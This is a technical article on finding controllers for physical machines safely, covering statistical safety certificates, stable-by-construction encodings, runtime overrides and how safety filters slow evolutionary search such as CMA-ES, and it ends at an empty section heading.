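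Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, on real data from digital marketing and on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must climb a hill. They set the permitted error rate at 5%. On Mountain Car, the method with their strictest bound found a safe improvement with 900 recorded trials, or 400 when it also guarded against overfitting. A version that used a bound based on resampling and collected data as it ran needed as few as 50. This version wrongly declared a controller safe in less than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never did so on the other two problems. A controller counted as safe if its average score was at least as high as the baseline, so it could pass despite rare disasters.

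Each time the search tries again after a failed test, the risk of a wrong acceptance increases. The 2015 paper gave an upper limit of 2δ for the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in k rounds, where δ is the permitted error of each test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. With a δ of 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A single held-out test therefore suits a one-off transfer from simulation to hardware. If evolution continues on the machine, every new candidate needs a test, and the engineers have to correct for the total number of tests.

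*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several candidates at once and corrects less strictly for the number of candidates. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted candidates that are unsafe. At a rate of 5%, an average of five in every 100 accepted candidates could be unsafe. That may be acceptable when a bad controller only reduces sales, but not when the safety budget allows no unsafe tests.

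### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the approach to any kind of bad behaviour that a user can measure. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns for data D, and g is positive if that solution behaves unacceptably. The user does not need to know what causes the behaviour. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a page about a 2019 version of this work, gives the example of a medical researcher who marks the blood-sugar records that show dangerously low levels.

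The amount of data needed depends on the statistical bound. One version of the held-out test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the true average of a quantity between 0 and b after m measurements:

true average ≤ measured average + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, including damage that varies in severity. For pass-or-fail tests, however, it requires 14,979 failure-free runs to show that a failure rate is below 1%, while the exact calculation requires 299. In an artificial prediction problem with a δ of 5%, an algorithm that used Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 data points to return a solution in more than half of the trials. A version that used Student's t-test needed about 1,500 and kept its error rate below 5%. The t-test assumes that the measured average follows a normal distribution, so its guarantee is approximate.

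Thomas and colleagues also used a Seldonian algorithm to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new treatment policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. An ordinary learning algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 simulated trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. By the formula for failure-free runs, its error rate on this simulator is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

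In the diabetes problem, the algorithm chose a probability distribution over controllers instead of a single controller. This simplifies importance sampling because a trial's weight is a single ratio, the probability of drawing the controller that ran from the new distribution divided by the probability of drawing it from the old one. CMA-ES also draws its candidates from a distribution, so engineers could test a whole generation this way before drawing it. However, the certificate would apply to the average over the distribution, so individual candidates could still be dangerous.

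*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the held-out test to training language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by a different algorithm. The paper presents another way to turn a tolerated level of risk into a constraint.

### Learning where the simulator is accurate

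Held-out runs in the same simulator share its faults, so engineers need trials on the machine to find them. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which uses a few such trials to learn which controllers the simulator models accurately.

Mouret and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two parameters, and scored each gait by the distance covered in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten runs of evolution in simulation covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot. To find out why, they ran 5,500 experiments on the robot and 5,500 in simulation, and mapped the scores. The maps differed greatly, but many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. The simulator was accurate for those gaits but misleading for others, especially those that were fast and unstable or in which the feet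 slipped.

Nobody would run 5,500 real trials for an ordinary search, so the method estimates accuracy from about ten:

1. The program tests a few gaits on the robot and measures how far each real path differs from the simulated one.
2. It uses these differences to predict the simulator's accuracy for other gaits, based on their simulated distance, body height and final heading.
3. An evolutionary algorithm searches for gaits that combine a long simulated distance with high predicted accuracy.
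4. Every 20 generations, the robot runs the gait that differs most from the rest of the population, and the program updates its predictions.
5. After 200 generations of 40 gaits, the program selects the one with the longest simulated distance among those above a chosen level of predicted accuracy.

Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting the simulator's errors is easier than predicting the robot's performance from scratch, because the errors often come with simple signs. For example, in many simulators a robot bounces unrealistically high when it hits the ground, so a simulated body that rises far above the ground suggests an error.

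*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the gait found with this approach covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. Gaits found this way also did better on the robot than gaits evolved directly on hardware in 20 trials, or gaits found in simulation and then adjusted on the robot in ten steps. The task was easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes a later study that measured the same kind of disagreement between simulation and reality for a flapping robot, whose motion is known to be hard to model.

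The method improves performance after transfer, but it does not certify the ten or so trials on the robot as safe. Testing the gait that differs most from the others helps the method learn about the simulator but does little to protect the robot. A safety filter would have to start from safe seeds and test only candidates for which it could bound the simulator's error. For example, if a drone must stay at least 20 cm from a wall and the simulator predicts a clearance of 50 cm, the filter could accept the candidate with an error bound of 25 cm but not 35 cm.

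The prediction in step 2 is only a best estimate, so it cannot provide this limit. Engineers could instead fit a Gaussian process to the difference between simulated and real clearance and use a cautious bound. This would require the same kind of assumption as SafeOpt, but about the simulator's error instead of the machine's safety. That assumption may be easier to justify if the simulator already accounts for most of the sudden changes.

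### Bounds that cover every candidate at once

A held-out test avoids the selection problem by ignoring the search data. PAC-Bayes bounds, from statistical learning theory, allow the same data to be used for both the search and the certificate. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies these bounds to robots that must work in environments they have not encountered, such as a new arrangement of obstacles.

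They assume that the N training environments and the new ones come independently from the same distribution, which nobody needs to know. The cost of a trial lies between 0 and 1, and could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A common form of the bound is

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

P is a probability distribution over controllers, C(P) is its average cost in new environments and Ĉ(P) is its average cost in the training environments. The engineers choose P₀, another distribution over controllers, before they look at the training environments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how much P differs from P₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every P at once. The search can therefore try any number of distributions on the same environments and choose the one with the best bound, because the divergence replaces a correction for the number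 of candidates.

Majumdar and colleagues find P with convex optimization or gradient descent, but the bound applies however the search finds P, so engineers could also use CMA-ES. Suppose P₀ is the initial search distribution for a ten-parameter controller. During the search, the centre moves by two initial standard deviations in every parameter, which adds 20 to the divergence, and the spread shrinks to a tenth, which adds about 18. With 1,000 training environments, a δ of 1% and collisions in 5% of simulated runs, the bound on the collision rate is about 20%. If the search had stayed at P₀ with the same 5%, the bound would be about 12%. If a held-out test in another 1,000 environments also measured 5%, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 10%, so new data are better if engineers can collect them.

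Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated training environments to guarantee that a ground robot would avoid collisions in 87.9% of new environments on average. They used 2,000 training objects to guarantee a 70.6% success rate for a robot arm that grasps objects. The guaranteed rate for a small drone, a Parrot Swing, was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials inside a netted area. These trials agree with the guarantee but are weak evidence for it, because two failures in 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence.

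The guarantee permits collisions in up to 11.4% of trials, far too many for a machine that a single collision would destroy. It also depends on the simulator if the training costs come from simulated runs. Majumdar and colleagues point out that engineers can measure these costs on the hardware instead, without a model, but they suggest this for tasks that are not safety-critical, such as grasping. For a dangerous task, engineers would have to run uncertified controllers on the machine to obtain the certificate.

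## Controllers that are safe by construction or overridden during the trial

Strict filters reject many candidates, including safe ones. Engineers can avoid rejecting candidates by encoding controllers so that every parameter setting gives a stable machine, or by letting any candidate run and replacing its dangerous actions during the trial.

### Encodings in which every setting is stable

Suppose the drone from the earlier example has motors of known strength and flies in gusts:

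x′ = 1.2x + u + w

Here w is the push from the gust during one step. The controller u = −kx is stable only when the gain k is between 0.2 and 2.2, so if the search changes k directly, a large mutation can produce an unstable controller. The Youla parameterization, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this by giving the search different numbers to change.

Engineers first choose one stabilizing controller, such as k = 0.7, and keep it fixed. A model then predicts each new position from the last position and correction. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, call the difference between the measurement and the prediction a "surprise". The search changes only an extra correction, which depends on the surprises:

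u = −0.7x + q₀e₀ + q₁e₁ + …

The latest surprise is e₀, the one before it is e₁, and the numbers q₀, q₁ and so on make up the Youla parameter, Q.

If the model is exact, each surprise is the last gust. The extra correction does not affect later surprises, because the model accounts for it when predicting the next position, so a correction cannot cause a surprise that leads to a larger correction. The fixed controller halves the drone's distance from its path at every step, so bounded gusts and bounded extra corrections can only push the drone a bounded distance from its path. With a finite number of terms, every choice of the q's is stable, and CMA-ES could draw them from its normal distribution without a stability filter.

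For a linear machine, the encoding covers every stabilizing linear controller if Q can be any stable linear system. For example, setting q₀ to −0.5 and the rest to 0 gives the same behaviour as a gain of 1.2, which removes the effect of each gust in one step.

*Feedback controller parameterizations for reinforcement learning* (Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake, 2011) compares four ways to encode linear controllers, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE on a reaching task with a linearized flexible robot arm. Some natural but naive encodings performed very poorly, while the Youla parameterization had advantages in robustness and performance. The Youla parameterization's stability guarantee does not depend on how the search chooses the parameters, so it would also hold in an evolutionary search, which the experiment did not test.

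The encoding also makes recombination more predictable. As *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) notes, the response of a linear machine is linear in Q. If two parents both keep the drone within 1 m of its path in the same gusts, a child with the average of their parameters does too, because its position at every step is the average of theirs. The child can still hit an obstacle if its parents pass on opposite sides of it, as in the earlier example of the post.

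### Stable controllers can still be dangerous

With q₀ = 10, a single gust of 0.3 m causes an extra correction of 3 m in the same direction. The drone moves 3.15 m from its path before returning. If walls stand 1 m to either side and gusts can reach 0.3 m, q₀ must lie between about −1.67 and 0.67 when the other q's are 0. A search with this encoding still needs a filter for the walls, although it no longer needs one for stability.

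The stability guarantee also depends on the model. If the motors are 50% stronger than the model assumes, each surprise includes half of the last correction as well as the gust, so q₀ = 2 makes the drone unstable. Engineers can allow for such errors by limiting how strongly Q reacts. *Youla-REN* (2021) presents a set of neural-network controllers for uncertain linear systems, all of which keep the system stable.

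Barbara and colleagues extend the encoding to nonlinear systems such as real robots. For Q they use a recurrent equilibrium network, a neural network that has memory and is stable by design for any parameter values. The engineers must supply a stabilizing controller and an observer, a program that estimates the machine's state from its sensors. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) points out that engineers rarely have a controller that stabilizes a robot from every state. Its version starts from a controller designed to work near one state, but guarantees stability only near that state.

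Barbara and colleagues aim for a strong form of stability called contraction. For any two starting states a and b, with the same inputs afterwards, the machine's states must satisfy

|xᵃₜ − xᵇₜ| ≤ βαᵗ|xᵃ₀ − xᵇ₀|, where α < 1

The effect of the starting state therefore fades at a guaranteed rate. Unknown disturbances can provably break this property if the machine is nonlinear and its sensors do not reveal its full state. There is still a weaker guarantee that the response to these disturbances is bounded.

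### Behaviour that these encodings exclude

Requiring contraction rules out some useful behaviour. A controller that drives a robot to the nearer of two charging docks is not contracting, because two robots that start on opposite sides of the midpoint go to different docks and never converge. A walking gait with no external clock is not contracting either, because two robots that start at different points in the stride stay out of step.

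Stable encodings also exclude controllers that are unstable but harmless in a short trial. For example, a gain of 2.3 multiplies the drone's distance from its path by −1.1 at every step. In still air, a drone that starts 10 cm off its path is only about 16 cm off after five steps.

Another limit is that Q can have infinitely many parameters, so engineers have to approximate it with a finite set, as *On the control of a single flexible arm robot via Youla-Kucera parameterization* (2014) does. Even a simple controller can need infinitely many. To reproduce a gain of 0.4, the drone needs q₀ = 0.3, q₁ = 0.24, q₂ = 0.192 and so on, each 80% of the one before, so a search with ten terms can only approximate that gain.

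### One control step with a runtime override

A runtime override puts no limit on which controllers the search may propose. At every control step, the machine goes through the same procedure:

1. The candidate reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. The override calculates where this action could take the machine, and checks whether later actions could still keep it safe from there.
3. If they could, the machine carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the override substitutes the nearest safe action or gives control to a backup controller.

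Suppose the drone's motors can correct its position by at most 0.4 m per step, gusts push it by up to 0.3 m, and walls stand 1 m to either side. Within 0.5 m of the path, a full correction is always enough to keep the drone within that distance. Farther out, a long series of strong gusts can drive it into a wall whatever the controller does, so the override has to keep the drone within 0.5 m of the path.

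If the drone is 0.4 m to the right of its path and the candidate controller would push it another 0.1 m to the right, it could end up at 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.88 m. The nearest safe action is a push of 0.28 m to the left. A backup controller might push it the full 0.4 m to the left.

An override that checked only one step ahead would allow the original push, because 0.88 m is short of the wall. Two more strong gusts would then take the drone to 0.96 m and 1.05 m, even with full corrections.

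Engineers can calculate the safe region with the same barrier functions and reachable sets used for certificates, or have the override simulate the next few seconds at each step. They do this analysis once for the whole search, since the override protects the machine from any candidate. But the override depends on an accurate enough model, as a certificate does, and on sensors and a computer that work during the trial. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing rules for switching to a backup controller are too conservative and can, in principle, still lead to safety violations. They use reinforcement learning to find rules that leave the experimental controller in charge more often.

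### Self-preserving genetic algorithms

Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson (2023), in *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces*, combined overrides with evolution. Their algorithm evolves a population of 30 neural networks, each with 16 hidden neurons, for up to 500 generations. The winners of random pairings become parents, each child takes its weights from two parents, and mutation changes about 20% of the weights.

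Two safety mechanisms were tested. The first simulates the next step and switches to a backup controller if that step would be unsafe. The second, action masking, sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and lets the network choose among the rest. The network loses fitness whenever the backup takes over or the mask excludes an action.

All the experiments were simulated. In the first task, a cart balances a pole while staying within a set distance of its starting point. In the second, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. In the third, it packs a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. For comparison, Robinette and colleagues also trained controllers with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, under the same safety mechanisms. The table shows some of the average scores over 500 test episodes. The best possible score is 200 for the pole and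 1 for the lake.

| Task | Mechanism | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, limit 0.75 | backup controller | 166.5 | 200.0 |
| Pole, limit 0.25 | backup controller | 158.5 | 199.9 |
| Pole, limit 0.25 | masking | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Lake, 16 × 16 squares | backup controller | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Lake, 32 × 32 squares | backup controller | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| Lake, 32 × 32 squares | masking | 1.0 | 1.0 |

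Masking usually worked at least as well as the backup controller. As a possible explanation, Robinette and colleagues point to the knapsack task, where the backup disrupted the network's strategy by choosing an allowed item at random, while masking still let the network choose.

The genetic algorithm trained about 55 times faster than PPO on average, measured in computing time. On a physical machine, computing time matters little compared with the number of trials, and a full run of 500 generations requires 15,000 episodes.

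In 23 of the 24 combinations of task and mechanism, the evolved controllers took only safe actions in the tests. The exception was the pole task with a limit of 0.25 and a backup controller, where 96.1% of actions were safe. Robinette and colleagues do not say whether the backup was active during testing. Either it was inactive and the evolved controller had not learned to stay within the limit by itself, or it was active and looking one step ahead was not enough to protect the cart, as in the drone example.

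### Instinct networks

Djordje Grbic and Sebastian Risi at the IT University of Copenhagen used an override that is itself a neural network. Their instinct network outputs its own action and a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out a blend:

action = m · (policy's action) + (1 − m) · (instinct's action)

If m is 1, the policy has full control, and if m is 0, the instinct does. Intermediate values can be risky because a blend of two safe actions, like an average of two safe controllers, may be unsafe.

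In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, a genetic algorithm with 480 individuals evolved the instinct together with the policy's initial weights. Each policy then learned to reach new goals by reinforcement learning while its instinct stayed fixed. Every step in a hazardous zone reduced fitness by 10 points, so evolution relied on violations in simulation to select against entering hazards.

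Agents with this instinct had almost no violations, but the instinct was not the main reason, since policies that evolved without one had about as few, an average of 0.03. Those policies were much worse at reaching the goals, with a distance score of −11.3 against −3.9 with the instinct (0 would be perfect). When Grbic and Risi paired the evolved instinct with an untrained random policy, violations averaged 33.4, which is less than half the number for ordinary reinforcement learning but still far from safe. This result is more relevant to engineers who want to protect a machine from unfamiliar candidates.

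Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, designed a second version to work with unfamiliar policies. This instinct also receives the policy's proposed action as an input. They first trained a policy to reach goals in a simulation without hazards. Then they froze the policy, added 24 hazards and trained the instinct by reinforcement learning, which required the agent to run into hazards often. The instinct's reward was

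r = (1 − 100h) · m · 15p

where p is the progress towards the goal and h is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is multiplied by m, an instinct that intervenes without need earns less.

New policies then used the instinct while learning other tasks. On a task where the agent presses buttons, the median number of collisions over ten training runs was 608. Each run had about 64,500 episodes, so at least 99% of the episodes had no collision. The instinct greatly reduced collisions, but it made the agent move slightly slower and score slightly lower. Even so, 608 collisions would exceed almost any safety limit for a real robot.

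### How evolution comes to rely on the override

With an override, fitness measures the candidate and the override together. Suppose one drone controller stays near the middle of its path, while another always steers right and the override keeps it within 0.5 m of the middle. If fitness is time in the air, both get a perfect score. Mutations that make the second controller steer worse don't lower its score, so they can accumulate over generations. If the task is to inspect the right-hand wall, the second controller may even score higher, because the override holds it as close to the wall as is safe.

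The first instinct experiment shows this reliance. Removing the evolved instinct led to more violations, as described earlier, and lowered the distance score from −3.9 to −8.2, because evolution had shaped the policy to work with its instinct.

A controller's reliance on the override does no harm if the override stays on the machine permanently, but it is dangerous if the override needs equipment found only in the laboratory, such as cameras that track the robot. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy, and recommends logging proposed and executed actions separately.

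One remedy is to penalize interventions, as Robinette and colleagues did. This needs no extra trials, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. A penalty of 3 points per override will not deter a controller that triggers the override twice but gains 10 points by flying along the wall. A very large penalty favours controllers that keep away from the wall even where flying close is safe. Robinette and colleagues' masking penalty also applies whenever any action is unsafe, whichever action the network prefers. Networks therefore learn to avoid places where some action is dangerous, but do not learn to choose the safe action there.

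Another remedy is to switch the override off in simulation, where a crash does no damage, to see what a controller does without protection. If engineers do this only after the search ends, they may find that every controller fails, because selection has never acted on what the controllers do outside the safe region. Counting the unprotected simulation towards fitness in every generation avoids this problem, although the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

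The machine's logs can provide better evidence. If the override never intervened in a trial, the trial would have gone the same way without it. By the earlier formula for failure-free runs, 299 independent trials of one controller without an intervention show with 95% confidence that it needs the override in fewer than 1% of trials. This method requires no simulator and adds no risk to the machine, but it takes many trials and covers only the conditions tested.

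### When an override costs no performance

Engineers often assume that an override makes the final controller worse. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Under their conditions, the best controller that a search can find with the override performs as well as the best controller that is always safe by itself. The conditions are strict:

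- The override allows every action from which the machine can still stay safe, and replaces every other action with a safe one.
- Every trial starts in a state from which the machine can stay safe.
- The machine's behaviour, the rewards and the override do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same override stays in place when the controller goes into use.

A controller that is always safe never triggers such an override, so the best safe controller scores the same with or without it. No other controller can score higher under the override, because any controller combined with the override is itself a safe controller.

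Oh and colleagues state the theorem for reinforcement learning, but this comparison does not depend on the search method, so it should also hold for evolution. Another part of the theorem, that learning still converges with the override, covers only algorithms that converge without it. The theorem gives no limit on the number of trials. It also does not prevent controllers from relying on the override, since the best controller may propose a dangerous action that the override always replaces.

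The first condition is hard to meet because it requires knowing exactly where the safe region ends. If engineers assume that gusts can reach 0.35 m when the true limit is 0.3 m, their override keeps the drone within 0.25 m of its path instead of 0.5 m. The drone would then score worse on a task that rewards flying 0.4 m from the path. If they assume too low a limit, the override may fail to protect the drone. Wear can also violate the condition that the machine does not change.

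Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five runs per method. Calculating the safe region exactly is impractical with more than six continuous state variables, and these tasks have more than 40 sensor readings. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train an approximate override and its backup controller. One version simulated taking each proposed action and then switching to the backup controller, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. It had no safety violations in any run. A second version relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than training without an override.

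Both versions matched or exceeded the final score of ordinary reinforcement learning. The simulating version scored significantly higher than the other on a task that rewards driving fast around a circle. These results suggest that an imperfect override can be useful, at least in a simulator that predicts its own behaviour exactly.

The theorem applies to controllers that learn with the override active. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report that adding an override only after training often reduces performance and robustness. They studied ways of including the override in training, both in simulation and on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, and found that controllers that learned to account for it performed better.

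## How filtering affects the speed of the search

A filter prevents some candidates from being run on the machine, while an override allows all of them to run. How long a search takes on a physical machine depends mostly on the number of trials. A filter can reduce that number by excluding useless or destructive trials, but it can also increase the number by keeping each generation close to controllers that the machine has already run.

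### Search without a filter

Allmendinger and Knowles measured how lethal strings affect a search without a filter. Each run had a budget of 6,000 trials, but roughly three-quarters of all possible strings were lethal, and each one tested shrank the population. The conventional genetic algorithm's population died out early, after only about 375 trials, assuming it shrank evenly.

The table gives the average best fitness over 100 runs on two kinds of landscape. On the rugged one, the effect of each bit depends on ten others, and on the smoother one it depends on four. Every algorithm except random sampling flips exactly one bit per mutation.

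| Algorithm | Rugged, nothing lethal | Rugged, lethal strings | Smoother, nothing lethal | Smoother, lethal strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hill-climbers | 0.743 | 0.665 | 0.733 | 0.712 |
| Genetic algorithm, each parent the best of four random members | 0.728 | 0.707 | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| The same, with crossover for half of the pairs | 0.727 | 0.694 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Genetic algorithm, only the best string breeds | 0.721 | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.718 |
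| Random sampling | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The hill-climbers score highest on both landscapes when no strings are lethal, but their scores fall the most when some are. Their independence helps in the first case because a climber stuck on a mediocre peak does not slow the others, but climbers on such peaks harm the search once some strings are lethal. Allmendinger and Knowles attribute the reversal to this uncontrolled diversity, which makes lethal mutants more likely.

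The algorithms also handle losses differently. A hill-climber that tries a lethal mutant is lost along with its string, however good that string was. In the genetic algorithms, parents compete with their children for the remaining places, so a loss removes the lowest-ranked string and the best one survives.

Breeding only from the best string, the most cautious of these strategies, did better than the others on the rugged landscape with lethal strings. But it tends to get stuck on a single peak, and on the smoother landscape the less cautious genetic algorithms beat it even when there were lethal strings.

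Allmendinger and Knowles also varied the number of machines while keeping the total at 6,000 trials. With lethal strings, using many machines for few generations gave better results than the reverse. They conclude that developers should spend more of their budget on building prototypes at the start and less on prolonging the tests. In further experiments, they used reinforcement learning to choose the algorithm's settings during the run. One successful policy made the search more random only near the end, when losing a machine would forfeit few future trials, and only if enough of the population was left.

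A filter that recognized every lethal string would help the hill-climbers most. Their founders are all safe, and a climber moves only to strings at least as fit as its own, so the filter would refuse only mutants that the climber would have rejected anyway after a trial. The climbers should therefore do at least as well as they did when nothing was lethal, and need fewer trials. Real filters also refuse some safe candidates, so their effect on the search depends on what the program does with a candidate that fails the check.

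### Rejecting, redrawing and projecting

When a candidate fails certification, the simplest response is to reject it and run a smaller generation. The program can instead draw again from the same distribution until a candidate passes. If the boundary of the certified region is known, the program can also project the candidate onto the nearest certified point.

Refusing a candidate takes computation but doesn't use up a trial. If the boundary is flat and a round cloud of candidates is centred on it, half of all draws fail, so each trial takes two draws on average. If the centre is one step size inside the boundary, 84% of draws pass. Redrawing adds almost no time if the check is a short calculation. But if each check is a proof as slow as the one for the two-link arm, one refusal for every accepted candidate would double the checking time from 12 days to 24.

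Filtering slows the search mainly by distorting the sample. CMA-ES is designed for candidates spread evenly around the centre, but redrawing removes all those beyond the safety boundary. If the centre lies on the boundary, the accepted candidates are on average 0.8 step sizes inside it. If the centre is one step size inside, they are on average 0.29 step sizes further in than the centre. With random scores, the centre would therefore drift away from the boundary. When the best controllers lie close to the boundary, selection pulls the centre back, so the search uses trials on moves that partly cancel out.

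Rejecting candidates without replacing them distorts the sample in the same way and also leaves fewer candidates to choose from. Projection distorts the sample less. When the centre is one step size inside the boundary, projection shifts the average candidate by 0.08 step sizes.

Projection requires the nearest certified point, which a verifier that reports only pass or fail does not provide, so its users can redraw but not project. Projection also places trials at the edge of the certified region, where a Lipschitz certificate leaves no margin for error. When the search distribution is centred on the boundary, half of the trials end up there.

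### Why redrawing can shrink the step size

*Markov Chain Analysis of Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on a Linear Constrained Problem* (Chotard, Auger and Hansen, 2015) studies redrawing in almost the simplest possible case. The permitted region ends at one flat boundary, and the score rises at a constant rate in one direction. This describes a search that is close to a limit but still far from the best controller. The score has no maximum, so a working search should keep moving and increase its step size. In each generation, the algorithm tests λ candidates and moves its centre to the best one. It adjusts the step size from the length of its recent path, as CMA-ES does, but always draws candidates with the same spread in every direction.

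The difficulty depends on the angle θ between the direction of improvement and the shortest line to the boundary. At 90 degrees, the search can improve by moving parallel to the boundary. At a small angle, the direction of improvement leads almost straight into the boundary, and the search can use only the small component parallel to it. The angle would be small for a walking robot that could gain speed mainly by lengthening its stride but would fall if its stride became too long.

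Chotard and colleagues prove that a search with a fixed step size always makes progress, at a speed that settles to a constant. In their simulations, when the angle θ is small, each trial gains about θ² step sizes, with θ in radians. The search therefore needs about 33 trials to gain one step size at 10 degrees, and about 130 at 5 degrees.

If the algorithm adapts the step size, progress may stop. Chotard and colleagues prove a result for a simplified version in which the path contains only the latest step. In the long run, the average change in ln σ per generation is

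(E‖z‖² − 2) / (2dn)

Here z is the selected step in units of the step size σ, restricted to the two directions that matter (towards the boundary and along it). The damping constant d limits how fast σ can change, and n is the number of parameters. Without a boundary, a randomly selected step would have an average squared length of 2, one for each direction. The step size therefore grows if the selected steps are longer than random ones and shrinks if they are shorter.

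At a small angle the steps are shorter. The centre is already close to the boundary, and the algorithm selects the candidate closest to the boundary, so the step towards it is nearly zero. Movement along the boundary hardly affects the score, so it stays almost random and contributes about 1 to the average squared length. With two parameters, d = 1 and an average squared length of 1.1, the step size shrinks by about 20% per generation. All later steps together cover about as much distance as five steps of the original size, so the search stops near an arbitrary point on the boundary. The shrinking does not move the search away from the boundary, because the distance to the boundary shrinks along with the step size.

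For the longer paths that CMA-ES normally uses, the evidence comes from simulations. The step size grows if the population is large enough or the path covers enough generations. Halving the angle doubles the population needed or quadruples the number of generations the path must cover, so no fixed pair of settings works at every angle. Reducing the damping makes the step size grow at any angle, but also makes it grow when it should shrink. On a 30-parameter function with a single optimum, a search with low damping moved away from the optimum.

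Other ways of adapting the step size have a similar problem. Arnold (2011), in *Analysis of a Repair Mechanism for the (1, λ)-ES*, cites an observation by Schwefel about the one-fifth rule, which increases the step size if more than a fifth of the candidates are improvements and reduces it otherwise. From a centre on the boundary, the share of draws that are both permitted and better is θ/360, with θ in degrees. At 10 degrees this is 2.8%, so the rule reduces the step size even if the optimum is far away.

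### Projection on the same problem

Arnold studied projection with the same linear score and flat boundary. With ten candidates per generation and a fixed step size, projection made faster progress than redrawing at every distance from the boundary and at each of the three angles he compared. It also kept the search closer to the boundary. The difference in speed mattered mostly at small angles, where both methods are slow.

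Projection does better partly because of how the candidates are ranked. At an angle of 10 degrees, moving one unit towards the boundary raises the score by 0.98, while moving one unit along it raises the score by only 0.17. Under redrawing, a candidate that moves two units along the boundary but stops 0.3 units short of it therefore scores lower than one that moves half a unit along it and reaches it. Selection then depends mostly on how close the candidates are to the boundary. Under projection, every candidate that overshot ends up exactly on the boundary, so these candidates are ranked by how far they moved along it. The selected steps then tend to point the same way, which lengthens the path and helps the step size grow.

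With an adaptive step size, one method can therefore succeed where the other fails. Citing a later study by Arnold, Chotard and colleagues report that projection can solve the problem at every angle with one fixed population size and path length.

Adapting the shape of the cloud may also rescue a search that redraws. If CMA-ES comes to vary its candidates less across the boundary than along it, the angle becomes larger in the rescaled parameters. For example, reducing the spread across the boundary to a tenth of the spread along it turns an angle of 10 degrees into one of about 60. CMA-ES should tend to adapt the covariance matrix toward this shape because the selected steps are short in the direction across the boundary. Chotard and colleagues regard this as one reason to use covariance matrix adaptation on constrained problems, but their proofs do not cover such adaptation.

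These results assume a fixed boundary, whereas a Lipschitz filter expands its certified region after trials with large safety margins. Near the real limit, the margins approach zero and the region's boundary stops moving, so the theory applies best there. A filter can also slow the search far from any danger. If the engineers assume a Lipschitz constant L twice as large as necessary, every safe radius is halved and the search must take shorter steps.

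### Small safe regions in many dimensions

The same safe radius restricts a search more when the controller has more parameters, because candidates then tend to land farther from the centre. The initialization rule of safe CMA-ES, which aims to put 90% of the first candidates inside the best seed's safe radius r, allows for this. The largest step size that achieves it is

σ = r / √q

where q is the value that a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom stays below 90% of the time. (The chi-square distribution describes the sum of n squared standard normal variables.) With five parameters, q is 9.24 and the step size can be at most r/3.0. With 20 parameters, q is 28.4 and the limit is r/5.3. With 100 parameters it is about r/10.9.

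CMA-ES also tests more candidates per generation when there are more parameters, 8 for 5 parameters and 12 for 20. If the centre moves one step size per generation in a useful direction, it covers the distance r in about 24 trials with 5 parameters and 64 with 20. The rule sets only the initial step size, so the search can speed up later if it finds controllers with larger safe radii.

If the program kept the step size equal to r, redrawing would become impractical as the number of parameters grew. About one draw in 27 would land inside the safe radius with five parameters, and about one in six billion with 20. Projection would still return a candidate after every draw, but with 20 parameters practically all of them would lie exactly on the edge of the certified region. A smaller step size slows the search somewhat but keeps most trials a margin away from that edge.

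### Safe CMA-ES on test functions

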